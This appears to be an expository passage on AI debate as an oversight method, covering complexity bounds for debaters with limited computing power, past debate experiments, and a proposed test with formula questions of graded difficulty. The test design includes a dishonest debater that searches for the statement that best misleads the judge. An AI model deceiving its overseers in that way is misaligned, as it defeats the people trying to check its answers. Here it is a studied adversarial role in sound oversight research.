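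Barnes and Christiano conclude that the earlier results relied too heavily on debaters with unlimited computing power. They write that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which lies inside S2P. If they are right, many rounds between such debaters may decide no more than one exchange between unlimited ones, although more rounds can still save the judge time. Later protocols, including prover-estimator debate, try to relax this limit.

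### What the experiments say about the bound

In the experiments with hidden stories, the judge struggles mostly because it can't read the text. Kenton and colleagues found that all four model judges did better when they read the article than with any debate. A judge that can answer a question by reading the text doesn't need the debaters' computing power, but they can help by pointing it to the right passages. If the answer depends on one or two passages, an honest debater can quote them without knowing what the opponent will say, so it isn't surprising that one round did as well as three.

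As with the long lists of bits, neither a few quotations nor any fixed number of rounds would be enough to settle a question about the whole text, such as whether a word occurs an odd number of times in a very long book. QuALITY has no questions like this.

The questions without hidden information don't measure the bound either. The bound applies to families of questions that get longer, but a benchmark is a fixed list of problems with no common measure of size. Some of the mathematics or science questions may be hard for a model, but nobody has sorted them by the kind of argument a judge would need to settle them.

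A null result also doesn't show that a judge has reached the limit of settling every question in S2P. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from arguments because crowd workers with 90 seconds didn't make good use of them, and those workers were nowhere near that limit. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If two formats are each about 75% accurate and are tested on separate samples of 128 questions, their measured accuracies can differ by roughly ten percentage points by chance. Kenton and colleagues pooled several tasks to reduce this problem, but they could still have missed a modest benefit from extra rounds.

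The positive results have the same limitation. The 88% accuracy of human judges shows that debate can give them information they lacked, but not that it lets them settle questions beyond their own computing power.

### A test with questions of known difficulty

A test relevant to the bound would use families of questions whose complexity is known and make the questions gradually longer. The questions can all be about the same kind of formula, so that only their difficulty changes.

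| Question about a formula | Class | Prediction for one blind exchange | Prediction for many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any assignment make it true? | NP | accurate at every length | accurate at every length |
| Does the largest such assignment end in 1? | P^NP | accurate at every length | accurate at every length |
| If Alice and Bob take turns setting the variables, can Alice always make it true? | PSPACE | accurate for short formulas only | accurate at every length |

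The game in the last row is a standard example of the hardest kind of problem in PSPACE. With many rounds, the debaters can play it, and the judge checks at the end whether the formula is true. In a single exchange, each side can write a complete plan, with a move for every situation, and the judge can play the plans against each other. If there are 10 variables and Alice moves first, her plan has only 31 entries. With 40 variables it has about a million, while a many-round debate takes 40 moves. The bound would therefore appear as a gap between the two formats that widens with the number of variables.

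The test needs several controls:

- A solver program should write the honest side's statements. Otherwise a weak honest debater could look like a limit of the format, as in the errors that Khan and colleagues traced to poor quotations.
- The dishonest side should try many statements and submit the one that works best on the judge. In the single exchange, researchers can even let it search after seeing the honest statement, since a true winning statement has to beat everything.
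- Each format should have the same total length, and the order of the two statements should be random.
- The formulas should be ones that good solvers find slow, because many randomly generated formulas are easy.
- Model judges shouldn't be able to run code. A computer can try all the assignments of a 20-variable formula almost at once, and the judge would then need no debaters.

Testing three kinds of judge would help separate the possible causes of failure. The first is a program that applies the correct rule, to check that the statements work as the theory predicts. The second is a language model or person given the rule in plain words. The third is told only to pick the more convincing side. Researchers should also record how each judge performs without a debate. With about 200 questions per format at each length, they would have a good chance of distinguishing 80% accuracy from 90%.

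If the program succeeds on the first two families and the language model fails, the model is falling short of what one exchange allows, and better instructions or training might help. If the model succeeds on those families but does well on the game only with many rounds, its results fit the bound. They wouldn't prove it, since someone might still find a cleverer rule for the single exchange.

Success on long games after one exchange would be surprising, but the first thing to check would be whether the chosen games were easy. The bound is about the hardest cases at every length, so no finite set of questions can refute it.

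Researchers could then repeat the test using language models instead of the solver. If Barnes and Christiano are right about debaters with limited computing power, debates with many rounds should lose much of their advantage once the honest debater can no longer find the winning moves.
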